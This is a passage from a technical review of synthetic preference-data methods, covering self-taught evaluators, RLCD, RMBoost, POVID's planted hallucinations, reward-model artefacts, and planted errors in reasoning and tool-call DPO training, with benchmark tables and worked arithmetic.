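A separate model can check the labels more strictly. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, call Self-Taught Evaluators the closest earlier work. They start with an answer that meets or fails a fixed criterion, such as being free of made-up facts, and have a model write a counterpart that does the opposite. An independent auditor model must then confirm the label with the answers in both orders. If the auditor guessed at random, it would accept a tied pair only a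 quarter of the time on each attempt. Adding these pairs to ordinary training data raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4.

### Five rounds on RewardBench

RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. Wang and colleagues report these scores:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
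|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |

The first round produced about two thirds of the total gain. All the training instructions were reasoning tasks, yet the reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, while the Chat Hard score rose by 25.3. This fits the idea that the pairs mainly teach relevance. Chat Hard also suits the method unusually well because it draws on LLMBar, a test set in which many of the worse answers answer a related but different instruction.

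The gains were smaller on two other datasets with human preferences. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human quality ratings, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The order of the answers still affected the final judge, which scored 85.5 on RewardBench when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second.

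Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of judge on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2. This judge scored higher than the self-taught one after one round of training (85.6 against 83.9) but slightly lower after four (87.0 against 87.7). In the fourth round it was still better at reasoning, with 85.1 against 82.2, and worse on Chat Hard. An ordinary reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 overall, slightly more than the final self-taught judge. The synthetic pairs were therefore about as useful as a modest human dataset on this benchmark.

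In the most relevant ablation, Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for a bad answer to the original instruction. The judge scored 80.7 after one round, compared with 83.8 when the instruction was changed. Openly bad answers may be too easy to spot, or the model may be poor at writing realistic ones. Changing the instruction avoids this problem because the model only has to find a similar question whose good answer would fail the original one.

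The choice of instructions mattered at least as much. Changed-instruction pairs for coding tasks gave a score of 79.4, while those for reasoning tasks gave 83.5 in the same comparison. Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems gave 79.3.

### How the scores compare with later judges

Later judges scored higher, partly because researchers used the same pairs differently. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced EvalPlanner, which writes a plan for judging the answers and then carries it out. They reused the WildChat pairs, added mathematics pairs with correct and incorrect solutions, and applied DPO to the judge's reasoning. The chosen text was reasoning that led to the right verdict, and the rejected text was reasoning that led to the wrong one.

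Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning instead. About 17,000 of their 22,000 training pairs came from changed instructions.

The table adds two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
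|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, no judge training | 84.0 | 64.9 | 50.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, later version | 90.0 | 73.6 | 48.3 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general reasoning model | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |
| RightDiff, 8B (2026) | 86.1 | 76.1 | not reported |

The self-taught judge's RewardBench score was still respectable in 2025 and 2026, but its results on harder tests were much weaker. On JudgeBench, it did slightly worse than the untrained Llama model. Both answers there usually address the question, so recognising relevance is little help in finding the wrong one. (JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so a coin toss would score 25.)

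But relevance training doesn't explain every result. On FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers obey detailed constraints, the self-taught judge scored 46.8 and the untrained model 44.4. A judge trained to compare answers with instructions might have gained more than 2.4 points, though the test has only 205 pairs.

The later judges' higher scores also don't show that changed instructions are essential. In one ablation, Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner on 2,500 mathematics instructions alone, with no changed-instruction pairs, and its RewardBench score still rose from 84.0 to 90.5. Much of the progress evidently comes from training the judge to reason well.

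RewardBench has also become too easy for its scores to separate strong judges. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on the new version. Part of the drop comes from the format. Most questions in the new version have one chosen answer and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing scores 25% on them instead of 50%.

### Opposite prompts for the two answers

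An earlier method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), keeps the user's question the same but adds opposite descriptions of the answer. A model receives a conversation twice, once with a note that the assistant's reply is harmless and once with a note that it is harmful. The reply to the first version becomes the chosen answer, and the reply to the second becomes the rejected one.

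The wording of the two prompts should differ as little as possible, so that the answers don't differ in unrelated ways. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of short descriptions and drew a pair at random each time. They used one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines, covering interest, structure and relevance to the premise.

Each task had about 40,000 prompts. The writer was LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, in a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, then trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning. They compared this with RLAIF, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and an LLM judge picks the better one. People rated 200 pairs of outputs per comparison on an eight-point scale, adjusted so that the two scores add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5 each:

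| Task | RLCD against RLAIF, 7B writer | RLCD against RLAIF, 30B writer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 |

The clear advantage with the small writer nearly disappeared with the larger one. Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps explain why, in which they kept the RLCD pairs but replaced their labels with an LLM judge's. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the results of training on the original labels in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the main measure for each task. With the 30B model, it preferred them in 55% of comparisons on harmlessness, 47% on helpfulness and 36% on story outlines. The small model could write a better and a worse answer on request, but it was poor at telling them apart. Judges have improved greatly since then, so labels from opposite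 prompts may no longer be more accurate, though they still don't require a judge.

The method also needs the model to understand and act on the descriptions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the positive prompt isn't guaranteed to produce a better answer, because models misunderstand instructions and their outputs are partly random. It therefore adds a score for each answer, which the same model computes using the two opposite prompts.

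The reward models in the RLCD experiments did not match human preferences closely either. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the 7B RLCD reward model agreed with the human labels 52.4% of the time on harmlessness and 64.4% on helpfulness, compared with 35.6% and 60.6% for RLAIF. The RLCD reward model barely beat chance on harmlessness but still led to outputs that people preferred, perhaps because the human labels were also noisy or because the test pairs were harder to separate than the model's own outputs.

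Opposite prompts may also teach a model to write longer answers. In one printed example, the question is what Thomas Edison invented. One comparison model answers "The light bulb", while the RLCD model writes a long paragraph. The extra detail makes the paragraph look more helpful, but it wrongly credits Edison with the video camera.

### Choosing the label before writing

RLCD generates its two answers separately, whereas *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the second answer depend on the first. A model writes one answer, and the program sets whether the next should be better or worse. The model then picks a few aspects from a list, such as accuracy and completeness, and writes a second answer that differs from the first in those respects.

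This resembles planting errors in a finished answer when the second answer is supposed to be worse. Asking for a better second answer requires the stronger assumption that the model can improve on its own first attempt. For question answering, the method still relied on some human work, because the prompts also included a human-written reference answer.

Shen and colleagues made pairs with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and trained several small reward models on them. The table shows the accuracy of one, Gemini-Nano-1, on pairs from the original datasets:

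| Training pairs | Question answering | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RLCD | 60.2% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| RMBoost | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Original and RLCD | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original and RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Synthetic pairs alone were worse than the original ones, but adding them to the originals helped. Across four reward models and three datasets, original pairs mixed with RMBoost pairs beat original pairs mixed with RLCD pairs in eleven of twelve cases and tied in the other. Without the original pairs, RMBoost's advantage was less clear, with seven wins, four losses and one tie. Too much synthetic data could also make the reward model worse, as it did in a pilot study on question answering that used seven synthetic pairs for every original one.

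Naming the aspects improved accuracy. When Shen and colleagues asked only for a good or bad answer, accuracy with the mixed data fell from 68.0% to 63.7% on question answering, which was also the accuracy with the original pairs alone. On the other datasets, it fell by about two points. A model told to make an answer less complete has a clearer task than one told to make it bad, and the resulting flaws are probably more varied.

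Even so, the model often failed to produce the requested difference, according to an LLM judge that disagreed with the intended order in about 25% of RMBoost pairs but fewer than 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that RLCD's rate is lower because it changes only one aspect at a time. Another possible reason is that RMBoost rewrites an existing answer, so the two versions are closer in quality. Removing the disputed pairs raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on general instructions, and did not raise it on summaries, so some of the disputed labels were probably correct.

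With both methods, the chosen answer tended to be longer than the rejected one, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the original question-answering data. RMBoost used about 30% more tokens than RLCD. At April 2024 prices, making RMBoost's pairs with GPT-4 cost about $41 for question answering and $149 for summaries.

A model can also control how much worse an answer is, at least on average. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3. A separate reward model gave higher scores, on average, to answers written for a higher requested score. When Mistral-7B graded answers itself on a five-point scale, it gave about 80% of them a 4. Like the small LLaMA model, it was better at writing answers of different quality than at judging them.

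Xu and colleagues used this control to make the pairs harder over three rounds of training, requesting better rejected answers each round. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 21.5% to 25.9%. When they kept requesting answers with a score of 3, the win rate reached only 23.7%.

Some answers included the requested number, as in "Okay, here is a 10-score answer". Xu and colleagues removed these answers before training.

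## Planted hallucinations in image descriptions

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not in the image. Many hallucinations reflect patterns in text. For example, a model shown a knife and a plate may also mention a fork, because texts often mention knives and forks together.

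Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. The method uses answers with planted hallucinations as the rejected answers. POVID reduced hallucinations, but later studies found that reward models trained on its pairs learned to recognise edited text instead of checking the image.

### Two sources of false details

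Zhou and colleagues drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of questions and answers about images that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, had already been trained on. They assumed the existing answers were correct and used them as the chosen answers. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rewrote each one as a rejected answer. In descriptions, it added objects that often appear alongside the real ones, changed how objects relate to each other, or altered attributes such as colour. In answers to reasoning questions, it planted mistakes in the reasoning and changed the final answer only if the mistakes required it.

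One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected description adds fishing poles, which would be plausible in a boat, and mentions them three times.

The second method gets the mistakes from the model in training by spoiling its view of the image. A program mixes the image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the program adds more noise. With a moderate amount, people can still recognise the picture, but the model relies more on which words usually go together. In one example, the model completes a sentence about a knife and another object. The right word is "plate", but noise makes "fork" more likely. With too much noise, the most likely word becomes "pixel", because the model starts describing the noise.

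To produce this rejected answer, the model receives the noisy image and the preceding words of the chosen answer at each position, then picks the most likely next word. One mistake therefore can't lead to a completely different description, and most of the words stay the same. The program generates new rejected answers during training because the model's mistakes change as it learns.

The training objective is DPO with two rejected answers. Let c be the chosen answer, t the one with GPT-4V's planted errors and n the one from the noisy image:

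loss = −log σ( α log[p(c)/q(c)] − β₁ log[p(t)/q(t)] − β₂ log[p(n)/q(n)] )

The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each answer. In the last term, both probabilities are conditional on the noisy image, so the formula trains the model not to say "fork" when the image is noisy and relies on this generalizing to clear images. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) reports that the released code instead averages two DPO losses, one for each rejected answer.

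### Hallucinations before and after

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, first on the planted errors alone and then on both kinds of rejected answer. This took about six hours on one GPU. The table also includes the same model trained on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected mistakes in model answers.

| Training | Captions with a false object | False objects among all objects named | POPE | MMHal |
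|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 12.7% | 85.9 | 2.42 |
| Planted errors only | 39.6% | 6.3% | 86.0 | 2.65 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4% | 9.6% | 85.2 | 2.54 |
| POVID, both methods | 31.8% | 5.4% | 86.9 | 2.69 |
| RLHF-V, human corrections | 44.6% | 7.9% | 86.2 | 2.59 |

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. In MMHal, an LLM judge scores longer answers. Higher scores are better on both.

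POVID more than halved the share of captions with a false object, and the planted errors alone accounted for most of that drop. The POPE score barely changed. POVID also beat the human corrections on every measure, but it used far more pairs.

Amirloo and colleagues repeated the comparison on the newer LLaVA-1.6 with 5,000 pairs from each dataset. They also let the MMHal judge see the image, because the original judge sometimes marked correct details as hallucinations. With this change, the MMHal score rose from 2.75 to 2.93 after training on POVID's planted errors and to 3.35 after training on the human corrections. On POPE, training on POVID raised the score from 86.4 to 88.2, while training on the corrections lowered it to 84.4.

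After training on the full set of planted errors, LLaVA-1.6 named 73.5% of the objects known to be in the images, up from 68.1%, so it didn't hallucinate less by saying less.

In this replication, adding the noisy images to the 5,000 planted-error pairs lowered the MMHal score from 2.93 to 2.64. Amirloo and colleagues think the word-by-word method is part of the cause, because it can change half of a phrase and leave nonsense that the model would never have written. Their own method hides about 99% of the encoded image from the model and has it finish sentences that start with words from the chosen answer. If the result is too close in meaning to the original, the program generates another. Making these rejected answers requires no stronger model, and when the program generated them during training, the MMHal score reached 2.99.

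### Reward models that recognise the editing

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model that achieved the best results on 38 of 60 public benchmarks. ByteDance Seed chose not to use planted errors in the preference data for this model's reward model. The report argues that pairs made by planting errors often fail to generalise, because the reward model learns the patterns that separate edited answers from original ones. It names POVID as an example of the practice and cites three studies as evidence against the practice.

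Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on different datasets and tested each model on unseen pairs from every dataset. VLFeedback, the third dataset in the table, contains unedited answers from 12 models, ranked by GPT-4V.

| Reward model's training data | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

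With scores of 24% and 12%, these reward models picked the wrong answer far more often than they would have by guessing. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, where people edited answers to remove mistakes. A reward model that had only learned to recognise editing would therefore do very well on one dataset and very badly on the other, as these did.

Length explains only part of the reversal. The second study, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), found that the chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would be right about 68% of the time on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. The POVID reward model's accuracies on the two datasets, 99% and 24%, are both further from 50%.

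Li and colleagues also trained reward models that never saw the images. One of these scored 99.5% on unseen POVID pairs, compared with 100% for a model that saw the images. The model without images remained highly accurate when they balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. As an explanation, they point to descriptive details that GPT-4V tends to add along with its errors and that have little to do with the question. The fishing poles fit this pattern, since a reader could suspect them without looking at the photograph.

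Removing the images also made little difference on the other two datasets, where accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.4% (VLFeedback) and from 87.0% to 85.5% (RLHF-V). A reward model can therefore pick the preferred response nearly as well without the image even when nobody has planted an error, though planted errors made this easiest.

The third study, *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), mainly contributes an alternative, which ByteDance Seed adopted for image captions. ByteDance Seed cites *Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) as a second example of planted errors, but the objection doesn't fit that work well. GPT-4o inserted one to five false details into correct answers, and three other models critiqued the results. Each preference pair consists of a better and a worse critique, so neither is an edited copy of the other.

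Zhang and colleagues used the planted errors to grade the critiques. If GPT-4o planted three errors and a critique lists two of them plus one false alarm, the overlap score is 2 correct items out of 4 distinct ones, or 0.5. They combined this score with a rating from GPT-4o and used DPO to train a critic on the resulting pairs. With the critic's feedback, Qwen2-VL-7B improved on seven of eight benchmarks, and its score on visual mathematics problems rose from 61.4 to 73.2.

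### Why the same pairs worked with DPO

The failures above concern reward models. When Amirloo and colleagues used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, training was unstable and the answers collapsed. But DPO on POVID pairs reduced hallucinations.

Another of their experiments supports planted errors even more strongly. They took 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, kept the chosen answers, and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one containing hallucinations planted by GPT-4. After DPO on these pairs, the model scored 3.33 on MMHal with a judge that sees the image, compared with 3.00 for the original pairs. But its score on MM-Vet, a test of broader visual skills and knowledge, fell from 43.9 to 38.0, compared with 43.2 after training on the original pairs.

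The difference is probably because reinforcement learning uses the reward model on new answers. These answers are not edited copies, so a score based on traces of editing is a poor measure of their quality, but training keeps favoring whatever raises it. DPO has no separate score to exploit. It makes the planted details less likely and the original wording more likely, which can help even if the model makes little use of the image. ByteDance Seed's objection is therefore well supported for reward models, which it was building, but much less so for DPO.

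### A fixed phrase and a remedy

It is hard to tell exactly which feature a reward model has picked up from GPT-4V's edits. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test on text by adding a fixed opening phrase to some of the chosen answers. The reward model trained on those pairs learned to favour answers with the phrase. The phrase had no connection to quality, so the preference must have come from the pairs.

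Even an uncommon artefact can have this effect. Suppose 10% of chosen answers start with the phrase and no rejected answers do. The phrase's surface-feature accuracy is only 0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55, but every answer that starts with the phrase is a chosen one, so a reward model can learn to treat the phrase as decisive.

Liu and colleagues remedy this by re-pairing answers across prompts. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and add the four answers to two other, randomly drawn prompts. Six answers give 15 pairs:

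| Pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers to this prompt | 1 | unchanged |
| One answer to this prompt, one to another | 8 | the answer to this prompt wins |
| Both answers to other prompts | 6 | tie |

In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally chosen answers. The phrase is therefore equally common among winners and losers, so preferring answers that contain it gives an accuracy of 0.5. Over all nine pairs with a winner, the accuracy falls to (0.55 + 8 × 0.5)/9 ≈ 0.506. The ties discourage relying on the phrase more directly, because a reward model is wrong if it prefers an irrelevant answer with the phrase to an irrelevant answer without it.

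The same re-pairing could in principle be applied to POVID. For example, the reward model could be given a photograph of a kitchen with the two descriptions of the boat, with the pair labelled a tie. A reward model that only detects GPT-4V's edits would score the original description higher and be penalised for it.

With the re-paired data, the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues also used the old and new reward models to train language models with DPO. The language model trained using the new reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% using the old one, and scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.27.

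They argue that the re-paired data remove any influence of artefacts on the label, but a flexible reward model can still rely on artefacts. Every added pair contains at least one irrelevant answer, so the model could judge those pairs by topic and use the phrase whenever both answers are relevant. The ties can also train it to ignore real flaws. For example, a misspelled answer and a clean one count as equal if both are irrelevant, even though bad spelling is a flaw under any prompt.

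Li and colleagues left the pairs as they were and changed their weights. They trained a second reward model without images alongside the main one. Each pair's weight is the text-only model's share of the two losses:

weight = text-only loss/(text-only loss + main loss)

If the text-only loss is 0.05 and the main loss is 0.45, the label can be predicted from the text alone, and the weight is 0.1. If the text-only loss is 1.8 and the main loss is 0.2, the image clearly helps, and the weight is 0.9. Average accuracy on datasets that the reward model had not trained on rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on its own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

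Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from another vision-language model. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, selection with the ordinary POVID reward model lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6. Selection with the reweighted model gave 73.8, hardly better than no selection. Reweighting helped more against hallucinations. The MMHal score was 3.26 without selection, 3.43 with the ordinary reward model and 3.71 with the reweighted one.

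### Ranking answers that nobody has damaged

For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance Seed combined human rankings with automatic ones. Its best in-house models generated several answers to each prompt, and filters kept answers that differed in wording and meaning but had similar lengths. People then compared the answers on a five-point scale and marked and explained problems such as hallucinations. To save time, the team first showed them a ranking from the latest reward model, which may have biased them towards the model's mistakes.

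The annotators also picked one answer that needed little editing and corrected it. This adds answers that are better than the models' own, but it could reintroduce the artefact from RLHF-V, where the edited answer is always the better one.

The automatic rankings used questions with known answers and a required format, such as ending with "Final Answer:". A model answered each question several times, and existing vision-language models checked the results. Correct answers in the right format ranked first, wrong answers in the right format second, and wrong answers in the wrong format last.

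Suppose six attempts produce three answers of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third. They form 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 11 pairs with a clear winner. Format alone identifies the winner in the five pairs that include the badly formatted answer. Both answers in the other six pairs have the right format, so guessing picks the winner in half of them on average. The surface-feature accuracy is therefore (5 + 6/2)/11 ≈ 0.73, and a reward model has to recognise correct answers to do better. None of the answers is an edited copy, so there are no traces of editing.

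Captions have no single correct answer to check, so ByteDance Seed followed the method of Ye and colleagues, in which a model writes several captions and a program splits each one into small claims, such as "the boat is red". Other vision-language models check every claim against the image. The scoring also considers the number of claims, because the share of correct claims alone would favour very short captions, ranking one with three correct claims out of three above one with nine out of ten. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the resulting preferences reduced hallucinations on MMHal by 40.5% in relative terms.

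Zhou, who led the work on POVID, has moved in the same direction. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that data from outside models may miss the preferences of the model being trained. In its method, that model writes five answers to each prompt. A judge ranks them with the help of tools that detect or outline objects or write short captions, and the best and worst answers become a preference pair. Another model checks the pair, and if the pair isn't good enough, the method revises the prompts and tries again. The resulting dataset has 58,000 pairs across four areas, and the average gain across nine vision-language benchmarks was 3.66%.

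These methods produce more natural rejected answers, but they require judging every answer, which is the main work that degradation avoids. Edited captions are also still in use. For example, Li, Fan and colleagues used rules to make caption pairs in 2026.

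## Planted errors in reasoning steps and tool calls

Errors are easy to plant in calculations and tool calls (the code a language model writes to have another program do something), because changing one digit or one argument is enough to make them wrong. The preference label is nearly always right, since people don't prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. But the planted error may be in a step the model would never have gotten wrong, and when the two answers differ by only a few tokens, training with DPO can make the model less likely to produce the correct one.

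### Teaching a model to notice mistakes

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a training method for self-driving cars to written reasoning. A car trained only on perfect driving hasn't learned how to get back to the middle of the lane, so engineers shift its camera view during training and teach it to steer back.

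They used two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. One copy of each model learned from correct worked solutions. For a second copy, 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random places. Each error turned one step into three, as in this invented example:

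| Part | Text | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Add 478 and 365 to get 743. | no |
| Admission | Ah! I made a mistake. | yes |
| Correct step | Add 478 and 365 to get 843. | yes |

The training loss skipped the planted error. This is called masking, and it let the model read the mistake without learning to make it.

Wu and colleagues designed the multiplication errors after studying the mistakes that trained models made, such as forgotten carries and single wrong digits. To check that the planted errors matched real ones, they collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for the step where each solution first went wrong. These included the model's exact mistake in 95% of cases for Qwen, 99% for Gemma and 96% for Llama.

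Even so, the training helped only a little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5%. Accuracy on Sudoku rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama but didn't rise for Gemma.

A second test helps explain why. Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after their first error and had the error-trained models continue. Some of the errors were planted, and others were real mistakes by the copy trained on correct solutions:

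| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | noticed | 94% | 8% |

In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a real multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake, sometimes right after writing that it had made one.

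Wu and colleagues conclude that real errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't. This is probably because the program planted errors at random steps, most of which the model would have got right. To correct such an error, the model only has to write the step it would have written anyway. At a real error, the model finds the wrong step most probable, so admitting the mistake doesn't give it a better answer. Planting the same wrong digits that appear in real errors doesn't remove this difference.

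These were small models on toy tasks, and the real errors came from a sibling copy rather than the error-trained model. Wu and colleagues also tried using language models to plant more realistic errors, but they often flagged the mistake in their output or made one that looked unnatural.

The study used supervised training, in which a model imitates a text, and had no rejected answers. It is therefore not direct evidence against preference pairs, which train a model to avoid an error instead of recovering from it. But which errors are planted still matters for preference pairs, because if a model almost never makes an error, making it even rarer changes little.

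An alternative to planting errors is to start from the model's own failures. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) has an editor replace the passage where the model went wrong, then trains the model to write the replacement. It also describes a DPO version that uses the replacement as the chosen text and the model's original passage as the rejected text, but leaves comparing the two methods to future work.

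### Small edits that improved mathematics

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had more success with planted errors as preference data. They estimate that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes in mathematics are slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. Their method, RISE, uses the model's own solutions:

1. **Sample.** The model solves each problem five times. A correct solution and an incorrect one, judged by the final answer, form an ordinary pair.
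2. **Edit.** The same model plants a slip in each step of the correct solution, changing only about ten tokens. A filter discards edits that change too much.
3. **Train.** DPO uses the ordinary pairs and one to three edited steps per problem. For an edited step, the model sees the correct steps before it and learns to prefer the correct version.

RISE needs problems with known answers but doesn't need human preference labels. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). The last row is from a separate check in which the model was trained to imitate the chosen solutions, without the rejected ones.

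| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |

Edited pairs worked about as well as pairs with real mistakes, and combining the two worked slightly better. But imitation alone produced 6.9 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH, so the planted errors can't account for much of that gain.

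The edited pairs may have mattered more for other skills. On HumanEval, a programming test, imitation lowered the model's score from 43.9 to 31.1. Ordinary pairs alone raised it to 45.1 and RISE raised it to 47.5, so the edited pairs seem to help there too.

The choice of error types hardly mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced their list of error types with a plain request to introduce an error, the scores were 88.3 and 59.7. The edited pairs helped less with a newer model. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.00 after training on ordinary pairs and 75.06 with the edited pairs added.

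RISE and the self-correction study don't contradict each other. RISE trained models to get a step right the first time, using correct solutions the models had written themselves, and nobody tested whether the models got better at noticing mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also added a loss term that pushes the probability of a correct solution or step back up whenever it falls below its starting value. On this task the term raised scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, but the drop it counters can be much worse when pairs are nearly identical.

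### Tool calls that differ by a few tokens

In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew up a general checklist of eight tool-call errors, including a wrong tool name, a missing argument, an argument of the wrong type and an unnecessary argument. A large Qwen model then wrote a specific checklist for each tool, with examples, and used it to plant one error in each correct call.

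In one preference pair, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The correct answer calls a separate tool for each task. The rejected answer is identical except that it also gives the area tool the argument `"n": 4`, which belongs to the other tool.

When Cui and colleagues trained on such pairs with DPO, the updates became very small. Training lowered the probability of the wrong calls, as intended, but it also lowered the probability of the correct ones.

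The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, explains both effects. For a single pair, DPO changes the model's parameters in proportion to

β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected)]

Here m is the margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The updates are weak because the two gradients in the brackets nearly cancel. The gradients from tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, and those from later tokens nearly cancel if the model predicts them from almost the same text. Cui and colleagues partly blame a margin near zero, but *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the weight σ(−m) is one half when the margin is zero, which is not small.

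The remaining effect can push in the wrong direction. Suppose both calls end with a closing bracket, and the model gives that bracket a probability of 0.95 after the correct argument and 0.80 after the planted one. Suppose also that the two contexts are so similar that training can only shift the bracket's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) by the same amount in both.

Raising a token's logit by a small amount d raises its log-probability by (1 − probability) × d. That is 0.05d in the correct call and 0.20d in the wrong one, so the margin shrinks. To widen the margin, DPO has to lower the logit:

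| | Before | After lowering the logit by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket after the correct argument | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| Bracket after the planted argument | 0.800 | 0.595 |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The loss falls even though the correct call has become less likely. If ten tokens like this follow the difference, the probability of the correct call drops to 0.921^10, or 44%, of its starting value. The token that differs can't make up for this drop. If the model already gave it a probability of 0.9, raising that to 1 would multiply the total by only 1.11.

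The same arithmetic shows why the updates are weak. If the bracket had a probability of 0.94 after the planted argument, the two effects would be 0.05d and 0.06d, and the net push would shrink from 0.15d to 0.01d.

Real contexts are not this closely linked, and the loss may be spread unevenly over the tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that a significant part of the fall comes from a few outlier tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026) addresses the conflict by measuring, before training, how the update for each rejected token would interact with the update for the chosen answer, and weighting the tokens accordingly.

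### Where the lost probability goes

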